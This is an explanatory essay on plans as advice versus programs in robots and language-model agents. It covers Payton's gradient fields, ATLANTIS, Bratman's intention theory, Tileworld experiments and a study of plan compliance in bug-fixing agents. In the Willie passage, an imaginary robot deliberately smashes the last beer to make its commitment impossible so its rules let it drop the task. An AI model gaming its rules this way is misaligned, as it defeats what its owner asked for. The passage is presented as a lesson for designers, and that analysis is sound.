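Payton's remedy was to keep information that the planner had already worked out and then thrown away. To find a route, the planner divides the map into cells and gives each one a cost, which is high for rough ground or a predicted radio shadow. It then works outwards from the destination to find each cell's cost-to-go. If *c*(*x*) is the cost of crossing cell *x*, and *J*(*x*) is its cost-to-go, then *J* is 0 at the destination, and everywhere else

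*J*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) + the lowest *J* among the neighbouring cells.

A conventional planner starts at the vehicle's position, steps repeatedly to the neighbour with the lowest *J*, and records these steps as the route. Payton proposed giving the vehicle all the values of *J* instead. He called this a *gradient field* and drew it as a map of arrows pointing towards lower cost. Wherever the vehicle ends up, it can look up its cell and find the best direction from there.

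Suppose every step costs 1. The vehicle has missed a waypoint and is now 2 steps past it and 5 steps from the destination. The waypoint is 7 steps from the destination. A vehicle that must visit the waypoint goes back 2 steps and then travels 7, for a total of 9, while one that follows the cost-to-go reaches the destination in 5.

If the waypoint had marked the only gap in a cliff, the 5-step route would not exist, the vehicle's cost-to-go would be 9, and the arrows would point back to the gap. The field distinguishes the two cases without any note about the waypoint's purpose.

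The vehicle's ability to exploit good luck does depend on the costs in the map. Suppose that three of the five steps ahead cost 4 each because the planner predicts a radio shadow. Going forward now costs 14, while going back still costs 9, so the arrows point backwards even if the radio is working. The vehicle can take advantage of the working radio only if it also measures the signal and can discount the penalty. Payton suggested combining a signal-strength sensor with the field, though mainly so that the vehicle could back out if it lost contact.

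The same method works for a choice of destinations. If the planner starts its search from two acceptable goals at once, each cell records the distance to the nearer one. A vehicle might set out for goal A, which is 6 steps away, because goal B is 7 steps away. If obstacles push it to a place 8 steps from A and 5 from B, the arrows there lead to B, whereas a conventional route chosen at the start would lead only to A.

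Payton's paper describes the failure from a real drive, but it supports the remedy only by reasoning from the map and reports no run of the vehicle using the field. The reasoning is sound if the map is accurate, but the field's success at the rock outcrop would also have depended on how strongly it influenced the steering.

Computing the full field takes more work than finding a single route. On an open map of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, with the goal in the middle and the vehicle 100 steps away, a simple search outwards from the goal covers about 20,000 cells before it reaches the vehicle. The whole map has a million cells, about 50 times as many. If the best route also depends on which of 8 directions the vehicle faces and which of 10 fuel levels it has, the table grows to 80 million entries. The planner can stop the search a little beyond the vehicle, but then the vehicle has no advice if it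 strays outside the searched area. If the map changes, the planner may also have to recompute much of the field.

### Why the field is only advice

A gradient field gives a direction for every cell it covers, so it is a policy for moving around the map. If the vehicle simply follows these directions, it is running the policy as a program, much as it would run one of Schoppers's universal plans. This program is far more flexible than a list of waypoints, but the vehicle would still drive into a ditch that was missing from the map.

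Payton avoided this by treating the field as one more sensor, a "phantom compass" that shows the general direction to go. The steering software combines it with what the cameras and range finders detect, and any of them can outweigh it. If the vehicle has no position on the map, or the field has no value there, the software steers without it. The field counts as advice because of how the vehicle uses it, since the same table of numbers could also be used as a fixed program.

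Because the vehicle doesn't obey any one source, it can consult several plans. Payton suggested also storing the fuel needed to reach the goal from each cell. A vehicle with barely enough fuel but plenty of time could then slow down to save fuel. A planner that had to combine everything into a single route would need to decide in advance how to trade fuel against time.

### ATLANTIS and three-layer designs

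Gat (1992), in *Integrating Planning and Reacting in a Heterogeneous Asynchronous Architecture*, described a whole robot built around this idea. Gat worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and presented the design, ATLANTIS, as an implementation of Agre and Chapman's theory. It has three parts, which run at the same time:

- The *controller* connects sensors to motors in fast loops, such as driving towards a point while avoiding obstacles.
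- The *sequencer* switches these loops on and off, gives them their targets, and keeps track of what the robot has tried.
- The *deliberator* does the slow work, such as planning. The sequencer starts it, can stop it early, and reads its results from a database.

Like Firby's system, the sequencer tries another method when one fails. This only works if the failure is detected, so Gat's rule was that a routine may fail, but should almost never fail without detecting that it has. For example, a later robot, Alfred, checked whether its sonar readings made sense while it followed a wall, and stopped if it travelled more than two metres without a valid reading.

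Detecting failures matters more than it may seem. Suppose a robot has three ways of getting through a doorway, each of which works 70% of the time, independently of the others. If it always notices a failure and can safely try the next method, it gets through 97% of the time. If it misses one failure in five, its success rate falls to 91%, and in most of the remaining cases it continues as though it had reached the next room.

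Gat tested ATLANTIS outdoors on Robbie, a large test vehicle for Mars rovers. Robbie had to visit three places and had no information about the ground beforehand. Its initial plan was to visit B, then A, then C. On the way to A, its cameras detected obstacles that made C easier to visit next. The deliberator, which had been planning while the robot drove, advised the sequencer to leave A for later, and Robbie went to C next. The whole path was about 40 metres long and took roughly 20 minutes.

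Nothing was stopping Robbie from reaching A, so a system that replans only when something goes wrong would have kept going. But one run without a comparison only weakly supports Gat's claim that the work was evidence for Agre and Chapman's view. A robot that ran its plan as a program could have made the same change if its planner kept running in the background.

Gat also ran the system for more than 20 hours in a simulator, where a rover collected rocks, refuelled and photographed wandering Martians. When the next step of the plan was to go somewhere, the sequencer used only the destination, and the driving routines worked out the route round obstacles. When the next step was to collect a rock or refuel, the sequencer simply executed it. Even this demonstration of plans as advice ran part of its plan as a program, because the simulator did not model rock handling in detail and the sequencer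 had nothing to decide.

Several research groups arrived at similar three-part designs at about the same time. Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures* distinguishes the parts by what they store. The controller stores almost nothing, the sequencer stores a record of what has happened, and the deliberator stores predictions about what will happen. Predictions go out of date most easily, so it makes sense to keep them out of the controller, which moves the wheels.

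Robots with the same three layers can use plans differently. In ATLANTIS, the sequencer queries the planner and determines how to use the answers, though it can also request a complete plan and execute it. In 3T, a closely related design, the planner produces plans for the sequencer to carry out. To tell whether a system uses a plan as a program or as advice, an engineer has to look at what happens when the planner's output conflicts with the sequencer's own information.

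Removing the planner is a good test of the lower layers' competence. Gat reported that a robot without a planner could still navigate, though it had no strategic guidance. Competent lower layers also make the planner's job easier. At a 1993 contest, a robot named Alfred was the only one to complete an event that required finding a coffeepot in a maze and delivering it. Its planner used exhaustive search, and one person wrote all the contest code in three days. The task was made easier by an accurate map of the maze, and Alfred relied on a person to tell it when the coffeepot was nearby.

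### Plans as predictions

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar view in *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* (2022), which compares a school pupil who wants to be a doctor with someone trying to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940. The pupil knows the steps are school, college, medical school and residency, so it makes sense for her to put all her effort into completing each one. Nobody in 1940 knew the steps to building the amplifier, and the first concrete plans failed.

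Wentworth recommends making several plans in such a case and treating each as a prediction of how things might go. The inventor should then work on *robust bottlenecks*, obstacles that many of the plans share. One of his examples is being able to build prototypes quickly from odd materials.

Suppose the inventor has five plans, exactly one of which will work, and all are equally likely. Four need quick prototypes and one needs a certain crystal. Work on prototyping therefore has an 80% chance of being useful, compared with 20% for work on the crystal. If the inventor's favourite plan fails, the prototyping work will probably still be useful for another. The calculation changes if one plan is much more likely to work than the others. If that plan has a 95% chance of success, the inventor should simply follow it.

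Goal 2 is a good example of the mistake Wentworth describes. The vehicle treated a waypoint as something to achieve, when the planner had only predicted that a good route would pass through it. Wentworth's bottlenecks also cover cases where there is no map, such as the inventor in 1940, while Payton's field needs a map with costs on it.

Wentworth's main evidence is his own research. He changed his mind about what an aligned AI system should aim for, and found that most of his work was still relevant because he had concentrated on problems common to both aims. He was judging his own choices less than a year later, so the example illustrates the method better than it tests it. He also accepts that following one plan probably works well for people who are certain they want to be doctors.

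### How much weight to give the plan

Advice can be too weak to have any effect. Payton's drive first went wrong when obstacles outweighed the pull towards Goal 2, and a gradient field would have competed with the same obstacles, though Payton expected it to bias the vehicle "strongly" at that point. He also wrote that a plan used in this way can ensure that the vehicle keeps to the limits of its mission. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that the plan never controls the vehicle, because advice that always overrides other influences is effectively an order.

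Hertzberg, Jaeger and colleagues, in *A Framework for Plan Execution in Behavior-Based Robots*, made the strength of the advice an explicit setting. Their robot has a set of behaviours, such as approaching a place or picking up a book, each with an activation between 0 and 1. A step in the plan adds a term to the rate at which an activation *α* changes:

*c*(*Z* − *α*)

*Z* is 1 for behaviours that the step encourages and 0 for those it discourages, and *c* sets how strongly the step pulls a behaviour's activation towards *Z*. If other activities pull an encouraged behaviour towards 0 with strength *k*, its activation settles at *c*/(*c* + *k*). This is 0.1 when *c* is a ninth of *k*, so the robot mostly ignores the step, and 0.9 when *c* is nine times *k*, which makes the step close to a command. Hertzberg and colleagues had not yet fully built this on a robot, so they still had to find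 the right values of *c*.

Suitable weights for a plan's advice can be hard to find. Suppose a vehicle can pass a rock on the left or the right. Its sensors rate the left 0.8 because it is open, and the right 0.3 because it is cluttered. Its plan rates the left 0 because the map shows a radio shadow there, and the right 1. The vehicle multiplies the plan's ratings by a weight *w* and the sensors' ratings by 1 − *w*, adds them, and takes the side with the higher total. It should go right if the right is merely cluttered, but left if a boulder blocks the right and the sensors rate it 0. It makes both choices correctly only if *w* is between 1/3 and 4/9.

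| Weight on the plan | Right side cluttered | Right side blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Left 0.60, right 0.48: enters the shadow | Left 0.60, right 0.25: goes left |
| 0.40 | Left 0.48, right 0.58: goes right | Left 0.48, right 0.40: goes left |
| 0.50 | Left 0.40, right 0.65: goes right | Left 0.40, right 0.50: hits the boulder |

Only weights between about 0.33 and 0.44 give the right answer in both cases, and slightly different sensor ratings would shift that range. A better design excludes dangerous choices from the sum. Navlab's obstacle detector, for example, could override every other module. Once the sensors can rule out the blocked side, the designer can safely give the plan much more weight in choosing between the remaining sides.

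An engineer can test whether an agent is using its advice by running it on the same trips with and without the plan. If the routes hardly differ, either the plan is too weak or the agent didn't need it. If the agent stops without the plan, it lacks the competence this approach requires, and it should probably have a more detailed plan and a simple executive.

Another check is to look at the cost-to-go in the log of a vehicle with a gradient field. It should fall as the vehicle drives, with short rises when it goes round an obstacle. A long rise with nothing in the way suggests that something is pulling the vehicle towards an old target, as Goal 2 did. A value that goes up and down without making progress suggests dithering. For example, a vehicle halfway between two equally good goals can turn towards A, detect a bush that makes A's cost-to-go slightly higher than B's, turn back, and then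 detect another bush on the way to B. If it goes one step out and one step back each time, six changes of goal use 12 steps and leave it where it started.

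## Deciding when to drop a plan

A vehicle that keeps turning back and forth between two equally good goals would do better to pick one and not change its mind at the next few bushes. This kind of commitment lies between using a plan as a program and using it as advice, because the agent treats its decision as settled but can still reconsider it. PLANEX, for example, reconsidered only when none of its kernels was true. A designer has to choose what else should make the agent reconsider, and how often it should check.

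### Why settle anything in advance?

Michael Bratman's 1987 book, *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, sets out a theory of what plans are for. *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) summarises the theory by asking why people form intentions for the future when they could wait and decide at the time. One reason is that thinking takes time, and there may be little of it when they need to act. The other is that intentions help people coordinate with others and with their own later activities.

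His example is a plan to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Because he has settled on it, his spouse can arrange to meet him. The plan also gives him a definite question to think about, how to get to the airport, and his other plans rule out some answers. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he is meeting a friend then. That leaves a cab or a bus, and he only has to weigh speed and convenience against cost.

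Settling choices one at a time and sticking to them can save much thinking. Suppose a weekend involves five choices with four options each. Someone who keeps everything open has 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations to compare, while someone who settles each choice in turn looks at no more than 20 options. The second person may miss the best combination but will decide sooner.

The philosopher Donald Davidson likened an intention to an "interim report" on what seems best given what you now believe. On this view, if your beliefs change, there is no general reason to keep to the intention. Bratman thought this overlooked the work involved in changing your mind. Other plans soon come to depend on an intention, so reconsidering it means checking them too. He concluded that it is often reasonable to act on an intention that you would reasonably have dropped if you had reconsidered it.

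### A filter with an override

In 1988, Bratman and the computer scientists Israel and Pollack turned this theory into a design for an artificial agent in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*. The agent's plans are deliberately incomplete. For example, it might decide to buy a book without deciding how to pay for it. It could then also plan to spend all its cash at lunch, because it could still pay for the book by card.

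One part of the agent looks for ways to fill in the plan, and another proposes new options when the surroundings change. The agent then handles each option as follows:

1. A *compatibility filter* checks whether the option fits the agent's existing plans. If it does, the agent considers it.
2. If the option doesn't fit, the agent normally ignores it.
3. A *filter override* holds a list of conditions that are important enough to reopen the plan. If an incompatible option meets one of them, the agent weighs it against the part of the plan it conflicts with. It may still decide to keep the plan.

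Suppose the hospital robot has a delivery to make between 2:00 and 2:10, and a request arrives for a trip at 2:05. The filter can reject the request just by comparing times. If the request is for urgent blood samples, an override would make the robot stop and compare the two jobs. An agent with this design can respond to an opportunity while its plan is still working.

The filter has to be much quicker than the thinking it saves, so it may have to be crude. Bratman and colleagues accepted that some filters would be "leaky" and let through options that conflict with the plan, while others would be "clogged" and block options that are compatible with it.

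The override is harder to get right. Bratman and colleagues illustrated the problem with Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie plans to fix a faulty screen by replacing the picture tube, and brings a new one. They called Rosie *cautious* when it reconsiders this plan and *bold* when it doesn't.

| What Rosie finds | Does Rosie reconsider? | Was that the right choice? |
|---|---|---|
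| Someone has turned the contrast off | Yes | Yes: turning it up is far cheaper than a new tube |
| The old tube is repairable | Yes | No: a repair is slightly better, but working that out costs more than it saves |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Yes | No: Rosie replaces it anyway |
| There is a spare tube, worse than the one Rosie brought | No | Yes |
| There is a spare tube, slightly better and easy to compare | No | No: Rosie misses a worthwhile improvement |
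| There is a spare tube, slightly better, but comparing them would hold up important work | No | Yes |

No override can always make the right choice about whether to reconsider a plan, because Rosie would have to know the result of its thinking before it started. An agent that reconsidered only when the new option was worth taking might as well take the option without thinking.

A designer can instead set the override for whole classes of situation. Rosie might reconsider whenever there is an alternative to replacing a picture tube, because tubes are expensive, but ignore other tubes, because the differences between them are small. If thinking takes 5 minutes, and one alternative in five saves 30 minutes while the rest save nothing, reconsidering saves a net average of 1 minute each time (30/5 − 5). If a better tube never saves more than 2 minutes, thinking about other tubes always loses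 time.

### When to check

As Bratman pointed out in 1992, an agent that discovers it can't carry out a plan has to reconsider it, but it doesn't need to respond to an extra reason in favour of the plan. The difficult cases are in between. For example, you might arrive at the theatre to find that the tickets cost more than you expected, or learn on the way that there is also a string quartet concert. Thinking about it might change your mind, but the benefit might not be worth the effort.

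People rarely work out whether to reconsider. Bratman thought they mostly rely on habits, which he judged by their long-term results. A robot's designer has to choose these habits, and a simple calculation can help. If a check costs 1 and following a stale plan costs 20, checking is worthwhile when the chance *p* that the plan is stale satisfies

20*p* > 1, or *p* > 5%.

The chance that a plan has gone stale grows with the number of steps since the last check. If the agent checks once that chance passes 5%, a plan with a 1% chance of going stale at each step needs a check about every 6 steps (1 − 0.99⁶ = 5.9%). At 0.1% a step, the agent can wait 52 steps, and at 6% it should check at every step.

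The loss of 20 should include only losses that a check can prevent. If the agent has no better alternative to a stale plan, checking whether the plan is stale isn't worthwhile. If a sensor misses one stale plan in four, the benefit of checking falls from 20 to 15, which raises the threshold to 6.7%. Before an irreversible step that could lose 1,000, the agent should check if the chance that the plan is stale exceeds 0.1%.

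### The Tileworld experiments

Researchers tested these ideas in a simple simulation, which Pollack and Ringuette (1990) described in *Introducing the Tileworld*. An agent moves around a grid, pushing tiles into holes and avoiding obstacles, while objects appear and disappear at rates the experimenter chooses. Pollack and Ringuette hypothesized that the best way for an agent to divide its time between thinking and acting depends largely on its surroundings.

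In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simplified Tileworld to compare bold and cautious agents in several environments. Their experiments supported the idea that commitment can improve an agent's performance. Martha Pollack, who had worked on the 1988 design, then repeated the comparison in a richer version of the simulation, where the agent also had to manage its fuel and could earn more points by matching the shapes of tiles and holes.

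In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change. She ran each combination 51 times, for a total of 7,854 runs of 80,000 simulation ticks each. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan. The least committed one stopped to consider every change it noticed.

The most committed agent had the higher average score throughout, but its advantage depended on how fast the world changed. The *t* statistic measures the gap between the two agents' averages relative to the random variation between runs:

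| Rate of change | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *t* | 1.1 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 3.2 | 0.7 |

At the slowest and fastest rates, chance could easily explain the gap. The gap also rose to a peak and then shrank. Pollack's explanation is that an agent in a slow world has plenty of time to think, so commitment saves little. As the world speeds up, wasted thinking does more harm, but so do missed opportunities, because the agent can complete only a small share of the available tasks. In the fastest world, both agents did very badly.

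Ten years after Kinny and Georgeff's work, Schut and Wooldridge's *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001) found that a cautious agent could sometimes outperform a bold one. The bold agent never replanned until it finished its plan, while the cautious one replanned before every action. Both were tested on a 20-by-20 grid in 25 trials of 15,000 steps each. When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slowly changing worlds, but the cautious one overtook it at a rate of change of about 28. When making a plan took 4 steps, the cautious agent's performance suffered most because it planned so often.

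The results can be reconciled. Commitment saves thinking time, so it helps less when thinking takes no time. Schut and Wooldridge's bold agent also had no way to override its plan, so it kept heading for a hole that had already disappeared. A designer who wants a bold agent should at least let it abandon a goal that no longer exists.

Schut and Wooldridge's main proposal was an agent that chooses for itself when to reconsider. It treats thinking as one more action, and takes it when the estimated benefit is greater than that of carrying on. In the Tileworld, the agent continues with its plan as long as

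*d* ≤ *D*/*n*

where *d* is the distance to its chosen hole, *D* is the average distance to a location on the grid, and *n* is the estimated number of new holes since it last thought. Suppose *d* is 4 and *D* is 10. After two new holes, *D*/*n* is 5 and the agent keeps going. After three it is 3.3, so one of the new holes is probably closer and the agent reconsiders.

When planning took no time, this adaptive agent beat the other two at every rate of change. When planning took a long time, it was about as effective as the bold agent but made far fewer moves.

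Schut and Wooldridge told the adaptive agent how often holes appear and kept that rate fixed. A designer can't do either for an agent working in a hospital. Their formula also leaves out the time spent planning. As planning became slower, the agent reconsidered sooner, because more holes could appear while it was thinking. They defended this behaviour, but without planning time the formula can't determine when another round of planning would take too long. An engineer deciding how often a language-model agent should replan must also weigh the risk of missing changes against the time spent planning.

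### Switching when another choice is worth more

An agent that has already worked out the value of each choice can reconsider with very little computation, since it only has to compare two numbers. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) studied this case for *options*, which are actions that last many steps, such as "go to the east hatch". An option consists of a policy to follow, the situations in which the agent can start it, and a rule for when it ends.

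Let *Q*(*s*, *o*) be the value of continuing with option *o* from situation *s*, and *V*(*s*) the value of choosing again there by the agent's usual policy. Both assume that the agent will finish every option it chooses. Sutton and colleagues proved that an agent which interrupts its option when

*Q*(*s*, *o*) < *V*(*s*)

never does worse on average than one that always finishes. If it has any chance of reaching a situation in which it would interrupt, it does strictly better.

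Suppose the robot is on its way to the east hatch when it meets a crowd. Continuing is now worth 6, but choosing again is worth 8 because the west hatch is clear, so switching gains 2. If the robot meets a crowd like this on half of its trips, and future rewards count as much as present ones, switching raises the average value of setting out by at least 1.

Switching can't make the robot worse off. Suppose it may interrupt only one option and must then finish every option it chooses. It behaves as before unless it reaches a situation where choosing again is worth more than continuing, and there it gains. The same argument applies to each further interruption, however many the robot makes.

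Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the effect with an agent that navigated between seven landmarks. When it had to reach each landmark before heading for the next, the trip took 600 steps. When it could switch early, it cut the corners and took 474, compared with 425 for the best possible route. Switching early therefore removed 72% of the avoidable steps without any new planning. Payton's vehicle could have done the same at Goal 2.

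The theorem's apparent case against commitment relies on exact values that include everything that matters. If a nurse is waiting at the east hatch and the robot's reward counts only its travel time, the value of 8 for going west is too high. Bratman's point about coordination applies even to an agent that can think instantly, unless the designer includes other people's reliance on the plan in the reward.

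Errors in the estimated values can also make the robot switch needlessly. Suppose continuing is really worth 8 and switching is worth 6, so the robot should continue. Each estimate is equally likely to be 1.5 too high or 1.5 too low, independently of the other. If the robot underestimates continuing at 6.5 and overestimates switching at 7.5, it switches and loses 2. This happens on a quarter of checks. If the errors change at every check, the robot has a 76% chance of making at least one needless switch in five checks (1 − 0.75⁵). With four alternatives, each worth 6, the chance of a mistake on a single check rises from 25% to 47%, because when the robot underestimates continuing, it only has to overestimate one alternative to switch.

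A simple remedy is to switch only if the alternative looks better by at least a set margin, such as 1.5. That prevents every needless switch in the two-choice example, where the largest false advantage is 1. If switching is really worth 8 and continuing only 6, the robot still switches on three checks out of four, as it would without the margin. However, the robot is more likely to miss smaller improvements. If the alternative is worth 7 instead of 8, the margin cuts the chance of switching from three in four to one in four.

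Needless switching might also explain why Schut and Wooldridge's cautious agent did worse in slowly changing worlds even when planning took no time. The agent could have turned back and forth between two equally close holes, though they don't report testing this.

### Is having a plan a reason to follow it?

The reasons discussed so far for keeping to a plan are to save effort, avoid mistakes and coordinate with others. Philosophers disagree about whether having a plan can itself be a reason to follow it, even if the agent has reconsidered and can see that something else would now be better.

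Gregory Kavka devised the best-known test case in 1983. A billionaire offers you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm (Somers, 2010, *Kavka's toxin puzzle*). He will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which would be in your account hours before the afternoon.

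By the afternoon, drinking the toxin can only make you ill, so you have no reason to do it. You can foresee this tonight, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to drink it. Kavka took the puzzle to show that people can't form an intention just because they would profit from having it.

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended *resolute choice*, in which an agent adopts the plan with the best overall result and carries it out even when it would prefer something else at the time. A *sophisticated* agent predicts its later preferences and adopts only plans it will then want to follow. In the toxin puzzle, if a day's illness is as bad as losing $10,000, a resolute agent drinks the toxin and ends up $990,000 better off. A sophisticated agent can't form the intention to drink it, so it doesn't win the $1 million.

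The argument for resolution is that resolute agents do better by their own standards. The obvious objection is that, in the toxin puzzle, the money has already arrived by the afternoon, so drinking the toxin gains the agent nothing. A resolute agent would have to ignore this and drink because it decided to the day before.

In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman (1999) looked for a position between resolution and sophistication. According to Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, he thought that resolution leaves people unable to change course when they re-evaluate their options, and that sophistication can't explain why they should sometimes resist a change in their preferences. Bratman's answer was a *no-regret* condition. Roughly, you should keep to a plan despite a new preference if, when the plan is over, you would be glad you had kept to it and would regret giving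 in.

Suppose you plan to have one glass of wine at dinner because you have work to do afterwards. When the bottle comes round again, you would prefer a second glass, but you would regret it by the end of the evening. Under the no-regret condition, you should keep to your plan. You would regret drinking the toxin, so you shouldn't drink it and can't rationally intend to. Bratman therefore agrees with the resolute agent about the wine and with the sophisticated agent about the toxin.

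Philosophers still disagree about why future regret should matter now. *What on Earth Was I Thinking* (Hinchman, 2017) says that Bratman first defended stable intentions on practical grounds and later based the no-regret condition on a theory of what gives an intention the authority to represent the agent. Hinchman instead emphasises trust in yourself, and says the regret to avoid is looking back and wondering how you could have trusted that intention.

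A conjecture in Bratman's 1992 paper may be the most useful part of this dispute for an agent's designer. Bratman thought a person could justify not reconsidering a plan by pointing to a habit that works well in the long run. But he restricted this defence, because someone who sees that breaking a rule would be better and follows it anyway is merely worshipping the rule. He suggested that designers of artificial planners might not need the restriction, because they choose an agent's habits before any particular case arises and can reasonably judge those habits by their overall results.

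Two delivery robots share a narrow corridor. Every morning, robot B can let robot A go first, which saves A 8 minutes. B will do this only if it can confirm from A's code that A will give way in the afternoon, which delays A by 3 minutes. If A's designer makes it keep the agreement, A gains 5 minutes a day. If A would drop the agreement after the morning, B can see that in the code and won't let A go first, so A gains nothing. The no-regret condition might not make A keep the agreement, since by evening A might prefer to have kept the extra 3 minutes. A designer can still build a resolute robot, and should include exceptions such as a fire alarm or an order from staff.

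### Signs of too much and too little commitment

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque illustrated both failures with Willie, an imaginary household robot. *Practical Reasoning Agents* (Payne, 2013), a set of lecture slides, repeats the story. The owner asks Willie for a beer and is still waiting 20 minutes later, because Willie decided to do something else. The manufacturer then makes Willie more committed. This time the owner asks for a beer and then says "Never mind", but Willie brings it anyway.

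The manufacturer then reprograms the robot Willie to drop a commitment once it is fulfilled or becomes impossible. Willie fetches the owner's last beer, smashes the bottle in front of him and leaves. Willie can no longer deliver the beer, so its instructions allow it to drop the commitment. A rule for dropping plans therefore needs to stop the agent from deliberately making a commitment impossible in order to drop it.

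Payne also distinguishes commitment to a goal from commitment to the means of reaching it. A robot can replan its route at every corner and still keep pursuing a delivery that nobody wants any more. An engineer who counts only how often it replans would think it was flexible. It is better to record separately when the robot changes its route, when it changes its goal, and when someone cancels the goal.

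The log of an agent with too little commitment shows that it starts many more jobs than it finishes, often returns to an option it dropped a few minutes earlier, and leaves its plan unchanged after most checks. People may also stop arranging their work around the agent. An agent with too much commitment keeps going long after its sensors have detected that the plan is stale, or finishes a job after someone has cancelled it.

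Checks that waste time are easy to find because the agent records them. Suppose it made 1,000 checks that took 1 unit of time each, and found 20 stale plans, saving 20 units each time. The checks took 1,000 units and saved 400, so the agent should check less often, or only where plans tend to go stale. The agent has no such record of the checks it should have made but didn't. The engineer can instead sample 100 random moments when the agent carried on without checking, and use the sensor data to work out whether its plan was stale. If 12 of the plans were stale, and a check would have saved 20 units each time, then 100 checks would have taken 100 units and saved 240. That agent is too committed to its plans, even if every check it did make was worthwhile.

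## Plans in language-model agents, and whether they are followed

An agent built on a language model often has no rule for when to drop its plan. It can write a sensible plan in its first message and be doing something else ten steps later without having decided to abandon the plan.

A *language model* is a program trained to continue text. It becomes an agent when another program, called a *scaffold*, connects it to tools such as a web browser or a code editor. How strictly the agent carries out a plan depends largely on where its designer puts the plan.

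### Three places to put a plan

Many of these agents use a loop called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues described in a 2023 paper, *ReAct*. It works as follows:

1. The scaffold sends the model the task, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. All this text is the model's *context*.
2. The model writes some reasoning and chooses an action, such as opening a file.
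3. The scaffold carries out the action and adds the result to the context.
4. The loop repeats until the model submits an answer or runs out of steps.

Suppose the task is to fix a calendar program that crashes on 29 February. An agent in the plain ReAct loop has no plan and chooses each action based on what it has seen so far. It may still work in a sensible order, because its training included many examples of people fixing bugs.

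The designer can also put a plan in the prompt, the instructions at the start of the context. The plan might be to find the faulty code, write a test that makes the program crash, fix the code and run the test again. The loop stays the same, but the agent has extra text to consult.

The third option is to keep the plan in code outside the model. This scaffold gives the model one step at a time and determines which step comes next, so the model can't start editing until it has written the test. In a *planner-executor* design, one call to a model writes the plan and other calls carry out its steps. ReWOO, a 2023 system, planned every action before taking any.

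When outside code enforces the order of the steps, that order is a program, but the agent usually has some freedom within each step. An agent told to find the faulty code still has to choose which files to read. Payton's vehicle likewise followed its waypoints in a fixed order but chose its own way around the rocks.

Working without a plan takes the least effort and is often good enough for short tasks. A plan in the prompt takes a few minutes to write and leaves the agent free to adapt. Enforcing a plan with code outside the model takes more engineering and can force the agent through useless steps, but the designer knows the order of the steps in advance. The code can also prevent text on a malicious web page from changing the plan.

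### Why a plan in the prompt is advice

A designer who wants the agent to treat its plan as a program might write "You MUST follow these steps exactly" at the top of the prompt. This may make the agent more likely to comply, but the model still produces each action from its whole context, and the scaffold carries out that action whether or not it follows the plan. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, call such a plan "advisory" for this reason.

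The plan also becomes a smaller share of the context as the agent works. If the plan is 200 words long and each action adds 500 words of file contents and error messages, it makes up about 1% of the context after 40 actions. A small share doesn't necessarily mean a small influence, but language models tend to use material from earlier in a long context less reliably.

In the robot that Hertzberg and colleagues designed, an engineer could set a number that controlled how strongly the plan's advice influenced the robot's actions. A prompt has no such setting, so the designer of a language-model agent can only change the plan's wording or position and then measure what the agent does.

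### Eight plans for fixing bugs

Liu and colleagues made these measurements on 21,120 agent runs in the current version of their study, up from 16,991 in the first. They gave the agents real bug reports from public software projects, mostly from a set of 500 called SWE-bench Verified. All the agents used the SWE-agent scaffold with one of four models: OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 or Mistral's Devstral-small.

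SWE-agent's standard plan has four phases. The agent should navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch with more tests. Liu and colleagues compared this plan with seven alternatives:

| Plan in the prompt | Effect on the share of bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Standard plan | Between 38% and 65% fixed, depending on the model |
| No plan | Lower for all four models, but only slightly for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small |
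| Standard plan without reproduction | Lower for all four |
| Standard plan without validation | Much lower for GPT-5 mini, slightly lower for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Existing tests added at the start and end | Little change for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, lower for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Summary of the changes added at the end | Little change, except for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Patch before reproduction | Moderately lower for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, about the same for DeepSeek-V3 |
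| Standard plan repeated every five steps | Higher for all four |

Without a plan, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small largely kept to the standard routine, although GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction. The two DeepSeek models mostly went straight from reading code to patching it. They also lost the most without a plan, even though they had often departed from it when given one, so advice can evidently help an agent that follows only part of it.

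Liu and colleagues concluded that a poor plan does more harm than no plan. With no plan, GPT-5 mini usually checked its patches without being told to and did almost as well as before. It did much worse with a plan that ended with writing the patch. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small also reproduced bugs less consistently when the plan left out that phase than when they had no plan. Leaving a step out of a plan seems to act as advice against taking it.

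The DeepSeek-R1 results are much weaker evidence for this conclusion. When the plan left out reproduction, the model wrote its tool commands in the wrong format in 349 cases, so the scaffold couldn't run them. Adding a harmless summary at the end led to the same error in 413 cases. The results therefore reflect the model's sensitivity to prompt changes more than the quality of the plans.

Extra steps did harm when they came early and didn't fit how the model usually worked. Running a project's existing tests is good practice, and GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small did it without being told. When DeepSeek-V3 ran them first, it had to process pages of output before it had looked for the bug, and it often ended up trying to fix the test setup.

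Reminders probably use the fewest resources of any improvement in the study. In the earlier example, repeating a 200-word plan every five steps would add 1,600 words over 40 steps, compared with 20,000 words of other output. Liu and colleagues found that reminders stopped agents from drifting into side tasks such as exploring unrelated folders. However, they tested only reminders of the standard plan, and reminding an agent of a poor plan might make things worse.

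### Measuring plan compliance

To measure how closely a run matched its plan, Liu and colleagues sorted the agent's actions into phases and calculated three scores:

- *Coverage* is the share of the planned phases that appear at least once.
- *Order* is the largest number of planned phases that first appear in the right order, divided by the number of planned phases.
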